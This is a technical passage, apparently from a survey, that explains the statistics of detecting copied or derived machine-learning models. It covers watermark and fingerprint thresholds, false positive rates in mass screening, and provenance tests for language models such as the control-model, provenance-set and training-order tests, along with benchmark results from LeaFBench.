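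Fingerprints have a milder form of this problem. A classifier that tends to confuse cats with dogs may match many triggers for that reason alone. A language model that learned a false claim from the web may give the same wrong answer to several related questions. Some innocent models will therefore resemble the owner's model more than others across the whole trigger set.

Small differences in match rate between innocent models matter a lot. Suppose half of all innocent models match 5% of the triggers and the other half match 15%. The average is still 10%, but the chance that a randomly chosen innocent model reaches 30 matches is one in 19,000, about 2,000 times higher than if every model had a rate of 10%.

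If the matches on any two triggers have a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total is

$$\mathrm{Var}(M)=n\,p(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

If the outcomes of any two triggers have correlation $\rho$, the match rate over $n$ triggers has the same variance as it would over $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent triggers. With $\rho=0.1$, a hundred triggers are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a million are equivalent to no more than ten.

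A cautious formula gives some protection. PROSE marks a model by the structure of its closing sentences, and Sun and colleagues set its threshold with *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far a sum of independent results can stray above its average:

$$m=n\,p_0+\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\alpha}} .$$

With $n=100$ questions, an assumed rate $p_0$ of 2.95% and a permitted false positive rate $\alpha$ of 0.1%, Hoeffding's inequality gives a threshold of 21.5, rounded up to 22. The exact binomial calculation would allow a threshold of 10. The extra margin is useful because even if innocent models matched on 10% of questions, as one did in the medical version of the test, the chance of 22 or more matches would be about 0.03%. But both calculations assume independent answers, and an innocent model that tends to end its solutions with a sentence of the marked kind could produce all 22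 matches from that habit alone.

### Three rules for setting a threshold

If $p$ can't be calculated, the judge has to look at how known models score. Liu and colleagues describe three rules:

- **Independent:** the judge trains several independent models and uses the highest match rate among them.
- **Extracted:** the judge makes several copies of the owner's model and uses the lowest match rate among them.
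- **Mixed:** the judge averages the match rates of both groups. The published values lie exactly halfway between the other two thresholds.

The table shows the thresholds, in per cent, that the three rules gave for CIFAR-10 with 100 triggers.

| Scheme | Independent | Mixed | Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 |
| EWE | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 |
| DAWN | 1.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 |
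| Conferrable examples | 28.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 |

The independent rule catches the most copies, but it gives innocent models little protection. If the judge has trained ten comparable models, an eleventh has a one in eleven chance of scoring higher than all of them, ignoring ties. The extracted rule protects innocent models best, but a thief may need to alter a copy only slightly to get it below the threshold. Liu and colleagues consider the mixed rule the most sensible in practice. It avoids both extremes, but its threshold, halfway between two observed scores, doesn't correspond to any particular false positive rate.

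The extraction thresholds are also high because each copy began with the owner's weights. Liu and colleagues labelled a set of inputs with the owner's model and then fine-tuned that same model on the results. They chose this method to make the threshold as hard as possible for a dishonest accuser to reach. An ordinary mark rarely survives extraction into a fresh network, so most surrogates that a thief trains from scratch would fall below a threshold of 29% or 48% and be cleared.

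For some schemes, any threshold low enough to catch every copy would also flag at least one independent model. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the highest-scoring independent model matched 3.7% of EWE's triggers, while the lowest-scoring copy matched 2.0%. With dataset inference, which looks for traces of the owner's training data, the highest-scoring independent model scored above the lowest-scoring copy on all three datasets.

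Thresholds don't carry over well from one task to another, either. For conferrable examples, the independent threshold was 28% on CIFAR-10 but 14% on ten classes of ImageNet. Liu and colleagues nevertheless want one threshold for all claims, so the judge has to train a source model and prepare a trigger set in advance, using the owner's scheme. *IrisFP* (2026) instead calculates a separate threshold for each fingerprint from groups of pirated and independent models. This should suit each fingerprint better, but every claim then depends on the choice of comparison models, and an accuser who controls that choice can influence the verdict.

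### How much can thirty models prove?

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues used 100 trigger sets and 30 networks to get 3,000 scores for each scheme. These scores are limited evidence about false positives because they come from only 30 innocent models. Further queries would measure those models more precisely but wouldn't show how another innocent model would behave.

Suppose the test would flag a share $f$ of all innocent models. The chance that it flags none of $N$ randomly chosen ones is $(1-f)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest false positive rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a perfect record:

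$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/N}.$$

| Independent models tested, none flagged | The false positive rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

Most researchers test far too few models. *GENIE* (2024), which proposes a watermark for networks that predict links in a graph, criticises earlier methods of setting a threshold as inefficient because they can require up to 400 models. Even 400 models would be too few to show that the error rate is below 0.7%.

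Sun and colleagues used the same formula to get their 2.95% for PROSE, but applied it to the 100 answers from each unmarked model instead of to the number of models. They were careful not to pool the answers of their three models, because the models might differ in how often they matched by accident. But a fourth innocent model might differ from all three. With only three models tested, finding no false positives is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 63%. The true rate is probably far lower, since none of the three came close to 22 matches, but the experiment can't show how much lower.

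A judge can get a smaller figure by assuming that the scores follow a particular curve. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues fitted a normal distribution, or bell curve, and used it only for a 5% error rate. *GENIE* also assumes normality, but it reports thresholds for an error rate below one in a million, and its procedure needs as few as four models. Four models can give a rough estimate of the average score and the spread, but the estimated chance of a one-in-a-million event then depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The innocent models most likely to be accused are the unusual ones, and a bell curve fitted to ordinary models is most likely to be wrong about those.

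The calculation in the table also assumes that the judge's models are a fair sample of all innocent models. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues point out that a network's architecture and the randomness of its training can change its match rate. Their example is Frontier Stitching, a watermark that uses adversarial examples as triggers and expects the *correct* labels for them. Ordinary networks tend to get these pictures wrong. But a company that trains its own network to resist adversarial examples will get many of them right, and will appear to have copied a model it has never used, even to a judge who has tested 3,000 ordinary networks.

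Randomly drawn labels largely avoid the problem, because the calculation relies on how the owner drew the labels rather than on a sample of innocent models. The calculation holds for a network of any design, provided the owner really drew the labels at random. Tests with exact guarantees extend this idea to other kinds of evidence.

### Screening thousands of services

So far the judge has considered one suspect, whom the owner presumably had some reason to accuse. An owner could also test every service it can find. Suppose it screens 10,000 services, 10 of which run copies of its model, using a test that wrongly flags 1% of independent models and detects 25% of copies. A detection rate that low is plausible for copies the host has altered. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the test for abstract-image marks found only a fifth of fine-tuned copies.

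| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Independent models | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 102.4 | 9,897.6 | 10,000 |

On average, the owner would flag about 102 services, and about 100 of them would be innocent. Only 2.4% of the accusations would be correct, even though the test clears 99% of innocent models. The test would also miss three quarters of the copies.

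The general rule is easiest to state in odds. If $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{odds of copying after a match}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{d}{f}.$$

Here $d/f$ is 25, so a match multiplies the odds of copying by 25. In the mass screening, this raises them from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 40. If other evidence, such as a suspicious model identifier in the service's traffic, had already put the probability of copying at 50%, the same match would raise it to 96%. A judge therefore needs to know why the owner tested this service and how many others it tested first.

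For even half of the flagged services to be copies, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 4,000 without lowering the detection rate. To confirm such a rate empirically, the judge would have to test about 12,000 independent models and find no false positives.

An innocent service's risk of being accused also grows with the number of owners who test it. If 50 owners each screened the market with a 1% false positive rate, and their errors were independent, an innocent service would have a 39% chance of at least one accusation.

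The obvious remedy is to test the flagged services again. Szyller and colleagues propose a similar approach for checking one suspect model against 100,000 customers' trigger sets. The judge first tries five triggers from each set, then runs the full test only on the sets that pass. Each set has a probability of about $2^{-16}$ of passing the first round by accident. They estimate that this round takes an hour and a quarter, while testing every set in full takes seven hours. One or two sets would pass by accident, and the full test would almost certainly eliminate them, because their remaining labels are random too.

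A second round may achieve much less with a fingerprint, because new triggers made by the same method could flag many of the same innocent services again. Whatever made those models resemble the owner's in the first round would still be present. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, only one of the 100 innocent services would fail both.

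## Can the rate of false accusations be guaranteed in advance?

When an owner draws the expected labels at random, a judge can calculate the false positive rate without testing any innocent models. An owner who never planted a mark has no such labels, but three recent tests for language models try to give these owners a statistical guarantee too. Each test produces a p-value, and the owner accuses the host only if the p-value is below a limit $\alpha$, usually 5%.

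The calculation starts from a *null hypothesis*, a statement the tester assumes is true until the evidence makes it implausible. If the null hypothesis is true, the test will reject it with probability at most $\alpha$. This protects an innocent model only if the null hypothesis is true of that model. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the suspect model resembles the owner's model no more than other models do, and an innocent developer happened to train on the same web pages as the owner. The null hypothesis is then false, so the test is right to reject it, but the accusation of piracy is still wrong.

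The null hypothesis also determines what counts as copying. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of two models under the null hypothesis that they started training from independent random weights. This is true of a surrogate trained from scratch on the owner's outputs, so the test treats the surrogate as independent. The test found all 69 related pairs among 21 models, but an owner who can only query the suspect model cannot use it. The three black-box tests use other null hypotheses.

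| Test | Null hypothesis | Innocent models for which it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Control models | The suspect model agrees with at least one unrelated model as often as with the owner's | Those trained on data like the owner's |
| Provenance set | All candidate ancestors are equally close to the suspect model | Almost any, because some candidates are usually closer than others |
| Training order | The suspect model is independent of the order in which the owner shuffled its training data | Those trained on the same data in the same order |

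### Closer than every control model

Fine-tuning usually changes only some of a model's behavior, so a fine-tuned copy should still continue many sentences as the original does. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test this with unfinished sentences such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". They avoid sentences with an obvious next word because almost every model would complete those the same way.

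A given level of agreement means little by itself. The tester therefore also needs *control models*, which do similar work to the owner's model but are known not to be ancestors of the suspect model. The test has four steps:

1. Send $n$ random prompts to every model and record the most likely next token.
2. Calculate the share of prompts $a_F$ on which the suspect model agrees with the owner's model, and the share $a_c$ on which it agrees with each control model $c$.
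3. For each control model, check whether $a_F$ exceeds $a_c$ by more than chance would explain.
4. Declare the suspect model derived only if $a_F$ is significantly higher than every $a_c$.

The third step uses a *z-test*, which divides the difference by its expected random error. With $\bar a$ as the average of the two shares, the usual formula is

$$z=\frac{a_F-a_c}{\sqrt{2\,\bar a(1-\bar a)/n}} .$$

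A $z$ of 1.64 corresponds to a p-value of 5%, and larger values of $z$ give smaller p-values.

Making more comparisons increases the chance that at least one will succeed by luck. Nikolić and colleagues correct for this with the *Holm-Bonferroni method*, which sorts the p-values and gives each its own limit. With ten control models and an overall limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to the largest, which must be at most 0.05. This correction is stricter than necessary, because an accusation requires all ten comparisons to succeed, so one lucky result isn't enough.

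Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the suspect model agrees with the owner's model 420 times and with the closest of ten control models 350 times. Then $\bar a$ is 0.385, the random error is 0.0218 and $z$ is 3.22, which gives a p-value of 0.00065. The other nine p-values are no larger, because those control models agree with the suspect model no more often. All ten are below the strictest limit, 0.005, so the verdict is that the suspect model is derived from the owner's.

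The host then proposes an eleventh control model, trained on data similar to the owner's, and the suspect model agrees with it 430 times. The p-value for this comparison is 0.67, so the test no longer finds evidence of copying, although neither the suspect model nor the owner's model has changed. This correction could be right if the suspect model was also trained on similar data. But if the eleventh model was derived from the owner's, the comparison could clear a suspect model that was also copied.

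### More prompts, more mistakes

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections of public models. One had ten original models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 100 models derived from them. The other had 57 smaller originals, 383 derived models and 148 models with no known ancestor in the collection. In the table, *precision* is the share of positive verdicts that were correct, and *recall* is the share of derived models for which the test found the right ancestor.

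| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Recall | Smaller models: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% for the larger models and 82% for the smaller ones, and precision was between 90% and 95%.

Precision fell as the number of prompts rose because more prompts allow the test to detect smaller differences. If the closest control model agrees with the suspect model on 35% of 1,000 prompts, the owner's model needs a lead of about 3.6 percentage points for the test to reject its null hypothesis. With 100,000 prompts, a lead of 0.35 points is enough. Two unrelated models can easily differ that much in how closely they resemble a third, so although extra prompts make the test more reliable about its null hypothesis, they also make it more likely to flag an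 unrelated model as a copy.

These figures are also weak evidence of how often innocent suspects would be accused. Every suspect in the collection of larger models descended from one of the ten originals, so a mistake there meant naming the wrong one. In a separate experiment the tester named a single suspected ancestor, and precision rose to nearly 100%. But the false accusations in this experiment used an original chosen at random, whereas a real accuser would probably have noticed a resemblance first.

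Precision depended heavily on the choice of control models. With only four, chosen at random, it dropped to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised models for medicine and programming. A general chatbot is a poor control for a programming model, because any two programming models will agree more with each other than with the chatbot. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they can't put a mathematical limit on errors caused by poorly matched controls. Their 5% figure covers only chance variation in which prompts the tester draws.

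The test also depends on how the host formats its prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model text without a chat template, the test's AUC was slightly higher than Stemma's. In their main comparison, where some models used chat templates and others did not, the test's AUC was 0.556, and it identified 19% of derived models at a 1% false positive rate.

### Strangers more alike than relatives

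Kuditipudi and colleagues found a case in which the control-model test accuses an innocent model. It involves two models from Pythia, a family of research models published with their training data. Both have 1.4 billion parameters. One was trained on a large public text collection, and the other was trained on the same collection with duplicates removed. They were trained separately, so neither was derived from the other.

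| Model compared with Pythia-1.4B | Relation | Agreement on the next token |
|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuned copy | derived | 82.1% |
| Version trained without duplicates | independent | 79.8% |
| Second fine-tuned copy | derived | 77.1% |
| Ten control models | independent | 48.8–64.5% |

The independent model resembled Pythia-1.4B more than one of its real copies did, so any threshold low enough to catch both copies would also flag the independent model. With the ten control models from Nikolić and colleagues' own benchmark, the p-value for the independent model was about 0.00001, so the test would have wrongly classified it as derived from Pythia-1.4B with high confidence.

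Kuditipudi and colleagues, who designed a competing test, used prompts from the text collection that both Pythia models were trained on. But Nikolić and colleagues' data show a similar pattern with ordinary sentences. Two versions of GPT-2 agreed on 64% of prompts and two smaller Pythia models on 62%, while the average pair of original models agreed on 33%.

A control model trained on the same collection might have prevented the false accusation. Several such models exist for Pythia because its developers trained a family of models for research. A company with private training data would normally have to train one specially, at considerable cost.

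### A set of possible ancestors

A model can have several ancestors, for instance if a host fine-tunes a model that somebody else already fine-tuned. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore start with a list of candidates and return the set of probable ancestors. They measure the distance between the suspect model and each candidate by how often the two models' next tokens differ or how much their responses differ in meaning.

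The null hypothesis is that all the candidates have the same average distance from the suspect model. To test it, the method shuffles the distances for each prompt among the candidates 1,000 times, each time recording how far the closest candidate stands out from the rest. If the closest candidate in the real data stands out significantly more than in the shuffled data, the method moves it into the set and repeats the test on the remaining candidates. With distances of 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, it should pick out the two closest candidates and then stop.

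This shuffling is valid only if the candidates are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their names would not change the probability of any result. Equal average distances don't ensure this. For example, two candidates from one developer may give different answers from the suspect model on the same prompts, while candidates from different developers differ from it on different prompts. Qiu and colleagues assert in their proof that equal averages make the candidates interchangeable, but they don't show why.

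A more serious problem is that unrelated models are rarely equally close to a suspect model. The ten control models in the Pythia experiment, none of them related to Pythia, ranged from 48.8% to 64.5% agreement. Qiu and colleagues use 100,000 prompts, enough to reliably detect a difference of one percentage point. The null hypothesis will therefore usually be false even for an innocent suspect, and the method as described should put the closest candidate in the set.

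This rarely happened in their experiments, which tested 100 cases with a real ancestor among the candidates and 100 without. Precision and recall were both above 97%, so the method flagged at most three of the innocent suspects. However, the p-values do not match the theory. If the null hypothesis were true and the calculation exact, the p-values of innocent models would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The reported average was above 0.85. This error favours innocent models, but it shows that the nominal 5% is not the test's real false positive rate. The unrelated candidates were also picked at random from several hundred models, so few of them would have shared much training data with the suspect model.

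The guarantee is that, as the number of prompts grows, the set will include every true ancestor with a probability of at least 95%. This limits false negatives but not false accusations, since a method that always accused every candidate would also satisfy it. The proof also defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest average distance from the suspect model, so by this definition even an innocent model has an ancestor on any list of candidates.

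A second theorem by Qiu and colleagues does limit false accusations. Given enough prompts, the method will return exactly the true ancestors, provided that each of them is closer to the suspect model than any unrelated candidate is. This condition can fail. Nikolić and colleagues found that another original model was closer to the derived model than its real parent was in 7% of cases in one of their collections and 11% in the other.

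### What a model remembers about its training

Kuditipudi and colleagues' test avoids the problem of similar data by using the order in which the owner's model saw its training examples. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so two companies with identical data would still train on it in different orders.

The order of training examples leaves a trace because models gradually forget them. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) illustrates this with the open model OLMo-2 7B. After the model trained on an inserted text, its loss on that text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps, which means the text became much more predictable to the model. Over the next 175 steps, the loss rose again to between 2.50 and 2.55. At the end of training, a recent example has had less time to fade than an early one, so the model tends to give it a slightly higher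 probability. Potts, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the test, compares the model to a palimpsest, a reused parchment on which older writing shows faintly beneath the new.

Researchers did not always accept that order matters. The original study of Pythia found memorised passages spread evenly through training. Potts attributes this result to the study's strict definition of memorisation as word-for-word recall. *Position* (2026) also describes early experiments that found no effect of order and later, more refined ones that found an effect.

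To run the test, the owner measures the probability the suspect model gives to each of many training examples, then calculates *Spearman's rank correlation* $\rho$ between these probabilities and the examples' positions in the training order. A value of 1 means the model gives every later example a higher probability than every earlier one, and 0 means the probabilities show no overall tendency to rise or fall with position.

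### Why shuffling gives an exact p-value

The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the owner's training run. The proof has four steps:

1. The owner shuffled the examples at random, so every possible order was equally likely.
2. If the suspect model is independent of that training run, the probabilities it gives to the examples would have been the same whatever order the owner had drawn.
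3. The tester now draws $m$ new random orders and calculates $\rho$ for each. For an independent model, the owner's real order is just one more random order, and nothing distinguishes it from the other $m$.
4. The real correlation is therefore equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all $m+1$ correlations. The probability that it is among the $k$ highest is $k/(m+1)$.

If $\rho_0$ is the real correlation and $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_m$ are the others, the p-value is

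$$p=\frac{1+\#\{j:\rho_j\ge\rho_0\}}{m+1}.$$

With 999 new orders, an independent model has a one in a thousand chance of producing the highest correlation.

The argument doesn't depend on what the examples contain. Five examples, for instance, have 120 possible orders, so an independent model would rank them in exactly the owner's order with probability 1/120. This is true even if the independent model was trained on all five, because its developer shuffled them separately. That shared training would count as evidence of theft under dataset inference.

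For large samples the tester does not have to draw any new orders, because $\rho$ closely follows a known distribution. With $n$ examples, the tester calculates

$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

and looks up the p-value in a table of the t-distribution. Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.02 for 100,000 examples. Then $t$ is 6.33 and the p-value is about $1.3\times10^{-10}$, or one in eight billion. The trace itself is extremely faint, since the training order accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in the ranks. With 1,000 examples, the same correlation would give a p-value of 0.26 and prove nothing.

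### Results on 41 fine-tuned models

When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models on the models' own training data, they found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. Much of the remaining variation in log-probability arises because some texts are easier to predict than others. To reduce it, the researchers subtract the log-probability that an independent *reference model* gives to the same text.

They then tested 29 models fine-tuned from Pythia and 12 from OLMo. In the abstract, they report p-values of at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases, but their detailed results contain seven exceptions. Four of the seven had p-values below 0.0001. The other three, all derived from Pythia-1.4B, had p-values of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64, so at a 1% limit the test would have missed three of the 41 models. Those three had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about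 3 for the original.

The results for unrelated models agree with the proof. In more than 100 comparisons between a model and another model's training order, the lowest p-value was 0.014, about what chance would produce. The test can also tell apart Pythia models trained on nearly identical data, which the control-model test could not. It revealed an apparent labelling error as well. A published Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters showed no trace of its documented training order, but its p-value for the order of the other data version was about $10^{-60}$.

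The choice of reference model affects how many copies the test finds. With 20 million tokens of text from one Pythia model's training data, the p-value was $8\times10^{-20}$ when the reference was a Pythia model of the same size trained on the other version of the data. It was 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference and 0.21 with no reference. Few owners have a reference that matches their own model as closely as the Pythia one did. But an unsuitable reference can't cause a false accusation, as long as it too is independent of the owner's shuffle.

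### Running the test without token probabilities

Many services return only text, but the owner can still estimate a token's probability by repeatedly sending the beginning of a training example and counting how often the suspect model continues it with the correct next token. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on an unmodified OLMo model with 3 million excerpts. One query per excerpt gave a p-value of 0.00016, four gave $6\times10^{-7}$, and sixteen gave a slightly weaker result than four.

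This requires a service that will continue an arbitrary piece of text, and a chatbot may comment on the excerpt instead. It also takes many queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a test with 64 million tokens would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of a small OpenAI model. Their calculation implies 56 million requests, compared with 30,000 for LLMPrint, and a host would probably notice that many.

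Two variants need no queries, only text that the suspect model has already produced. One counts phrases the text shares with earlier and later parts of the training data, and it needs several hundred thousand tokens even when the suspect is the owner's model unchanged. The other retrains copies of the owner's model on reshuffled versions of the last part of the data, then checks whether the text is unusually probable under the original. In a test on OLMo-2 7B, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. This variant assumes the scores follow a bell curve, so its p-values are approximate.

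### Trusting the owner's training record

The proof's first step assumes that the owner shuffled the training data, and only the owner knows whether that is true. Suppose an owner trained on forum posts first and encyclopedia articles last. Most language models predict encyclopedia articles more accurately than forum posts, so an innocent model would appear to remember the later examples better. Owners who train in stages can avoid this by testing the order within a single stage, provided they shuffled the data in that stage.

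Repeated texts may cause a subtler error. When a text occurs several times in the training data, Kuditipudi and colleagues use the position of its last occurrence. Common texts therefore tend to get late positions, and independent models probably also predict them well, which could bias the test. The results for unrelated models show no sign of this bias, but the proof does not strictly cover repeated texts.

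Even a correct rejection of the null hypothesis does not always mean that one model was derived from the other. Pythia models of four different sizes were trained separately on data in the same order, and all of them matched that order, with p-values from $10^{-23}$ to $10^{-184}$. Anyone who repeated Pythia's training from its published record would produce a model that also matched, without using Pythia's weights. An owner who has published the training order therefore has to rule out this explanation.

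Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, partly because they fear copyright claims. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that such an owner could reveal the training order of only a subset, such as the Wikipedia articles. The judge would have to choose the subset, or at least see the owner choose it before the test. Otherwise, the owner could privately test 1,000 separate subsets and expect to find one with a p-value of about 0.001 against an innocent model.

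A dishonest accuser could also invent the record. The accuser could query the suspect model on 100,000 texts, sort them by probability, and present the result as a training order, which would give a correlation of 1. A commitment dated before the suspect model existed would prevent this. However, the accuser could still commit in advance to an order that runs from difficult texts to easy ones, which would correlate with the probabilities from almost any competent language model. The judge therefore needs evidence that the order predates the suspect model and that the owner drew it at random.

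## How often does a copied model escape detection?

Companies that build on somebody else's language model usually change it first, to suit a particular task or cut running costs. These changes can hide where the model came from, even unintentionally. Shao and colleagues measured this effect with LeaFBench, a benchmark published with their survey of language-model methods.

The November 2025 version covers seven families of open models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. Every family has an *instruction-tuned* model, trained to answer requests. Six also have the *pre-trained* model it came from, trained only to continue text. Shao and colleagues collected or created 149 versions of these models, covering 13 common techniques.

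Sixty-five of the versions have different weights. They are the 13 starting models and 52 public models that developers made from them by fine-tuning, merging, distillation or quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. The other 84 are the seven instruction-tuned models, each run under 12 settings. Some settings add a system prompt, such as one telling the model to play Elon Musk, while others add document retrieval or make the sampling of words more random.

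Comparing each of the 13 starting models with all 149 versions, including itself, gives 1,937 pairs. If every version in a family counts as derived from that family's starting models, 279 pairs are related and 1,658 are not.

### Most of the copies missed

Each test gives every pair a similarity score. AUC measures how well those scores rank related pairs above unrelated ones, but a judge needs to know how many copies a test finds when false accusations are rare. The *detection rate at 1% false positives* is the share of related pairs that score above a threshold set just high enough that at most 1% of the unrelated pairs, here 16, exceed it.

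| Test | What it compares | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | statistics of the weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | internal activity | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | internal gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| MET | distribution of replies | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| SEF | average meaning of replies | 0.581 | 28.2% |
| LLMmap | style and content of replies | 0.632 | 25.3% |
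| TRAP | replies to specially built prompts | 0.712 | 22.7% |

The last four tests, which are black-box, missed between 64% and 77% of the related pairs. PDF and HuRef found nearly all of them, but an owner can't use either on a service that keeps its weights private.

TRAP had the highest AUC of the four black-box tests but the lowest detection rate, so AUC alone would have been a poor guide to the best test. Overall accuracy is even less informative. Because most pairs are unrelated, a judge who cleared every suspect would be right about 86% of the time, more often than LLMmap (84%) or TRAP (82%).

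Some of the misses may occur because certain unrelated pairs are hard to tell from copies. Two of the seven families are Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They count as unrelated because neither has the other's weights, but they come from the same developer and probably learned from similar data. Pairs between these two families make up 90 of the unrelated pairs. If a test gives those pairs high similarity scores, the threshold must be set above most of them to keep false positives down to 16, and the test will then miss more real copies. A judge would face the same problem with an innocent model that closely resembles the owner's.

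### Changed settings and changed weights

The next table gives the black-box tests' AUC for each kind of change.

| Change | LLMmap | MET | SEF | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | | | | |
| Distillation | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| General fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning a small part or add-on | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Merging | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
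| Quantisation | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| **Settings** | | | | |
| General system prompt | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Retrieved documents | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Rewritten questions or added noise | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Role-play | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Sampling | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

In LeaFBench, distillation and fine-tuning weakened the tests most, leaving the majority close to guessing. One distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, started from Qwen2.5-14B's weights and then learned from another model's answers. Distillation here does not mean copying the owner's model through its outputs, so LeaFBench provides little evidence about surrogates that a thief trains from scratch.

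The detection rates may be low because the tests recognise a model only when the host has left its weights unchanged. The two models have identical weights in 97 of the 279 related pairs, or 35%. A test that recognised only these copies would therefore detect 35% of the related pairs, almost exactly MET's result.

More detailed scores support this explanation. In 13 related pairs, the suspect was an instruction-tuned model as its developer released it. The owner's model was that same model in seven of these pairs and the pre-trained original in the other six. Shao and colleagues report a partial AUC, which counts only false positive rates up to 5%, and LLMmap, MET and SEF all scored 0.763 for these suspects. A test would get that score by detecting all seven identical pairs and none of the other six. Converting MET's other scores to detection rates in the same way gives about 10% for fine-tuned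 copies and 18% for quantised ones.

These tests seem fairly good at recognising an unchanged model but poor at recognising models derived from it. This is understandable for MET, which was designed to check which model a service is running.

### Why pre-trained originals are harder to trace

All four black-box tests did much worse when the owner's model was pre-trained than when it was instruction-tuned. Their average AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.59 for the six pre-trained models and from 0.67 to 0.84 for the seven instruction-tuned ones. LLMmap's AUC for the pre-trained Gemma model was 0.26, so unrelated models usually looked more like Gemma than its descendants did.

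Shao and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models answer more predictably, which gives them a clearer pattern for a test to detect. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the explanation is instead chat templates, which most suspect models use and pre-trained originals do not. They removed the templates from every model in their own benchmark and remeasured the AUC for pre-trained originals.

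| Test | Usual formats | Bare text for every model |
|---|---|---|
| Control models | 0.461 | 0.993 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.535 | 0.738 |
| LLMmap | 0.480 | 0.577 |
| LLMPrint | 0.428 | 0.541 |

The difference in format explains nearly all of the control-model test's failure to detect copies. This test compares next-word agreement, and its detection rate at 1% false positives rose from 2% to 88% when the chat template was switched off. The other three tests improved much less, so something else must also be hiding the relation between the models. An outsider who queries a chatbot usually can't switch its template off.

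LeaFBench also exaggerates the difference between instruction-tuned and pre-trained originals. All 84 versions with changed settings run instruction-tuned models, so each instruction-tuned original shares its exact weights with 12 of them, while a pre-trained original shares its weights with none.

### Have other groups confirmed the newer tests?

Most reported detection results have not been checked independently. LeaFBench provided an outside check on LLMmap, MET and TRAP, but most later scores on it come from the designers of the test being scored.

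The exception is ZeroPrint, which Shao, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) after several of them had worked on LeaFBench. It replaces a few words in a prompt and measures how the reply changes. Han, Kang and colleagues reran ZeroPrint on LeaFBench in *SetPrint* (2026) and got the same AUC but a somewhat lower detection rate. Their own method, SetPrint, also measures how replies change, but it first subtracts each model's average change so that only the model's reaction to each particular alteration counts.

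Han and colleagues also ran LLM DNA, another group's method, which relies on a trained classifier. They copied the scores for LLMmap, MET and SEF from the ZeroPrint paper rather than measuring them again.

| Test | Benchmark | Run by | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPrint | LeaFBench | its designers | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| ZeroPrint | LeaFBench | Han and colleagues | 0.721 | 32.0% |
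| ZeroPrint | Stemma's | Zhang and colleagues | 0.617 | 19.4% |
| LLM DNA | LeaFBench | Han and colleagues | 0.806 | 29.2% |
| SetPrint | LeaFBench | its designers | 0.776 | 40.3% |
| Stemma | Stemma's | its designers | 0.967 | 87.8% |

Even the best of these LeaFBench results misses about 60% of the related pairs. More queries help somewhat. ZeroPrint's AUC rose to 0.778 with 14 altered versions of each prompt instead of four, which tripled the queries to 600.

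ZeroPrint's result may also depend on the questions it uses. The standard version uses code-completion questions, which gave the highest AUC of the five question sets its designers compared on LeaFBench. Questions about common misconceptions gave the lowest, 0.622.

Stemma, which asks multiple-choice questions that the owner's model gets wrong, has by far the highest detection rate in the table. However, its designers tested it on different models and left out comparisons of a model with itself, so its lead over SetPrint doesn't measure how much better it is. Their rerun of ZeroPrint suggests that their benchmark is no easier than LeaFBench.

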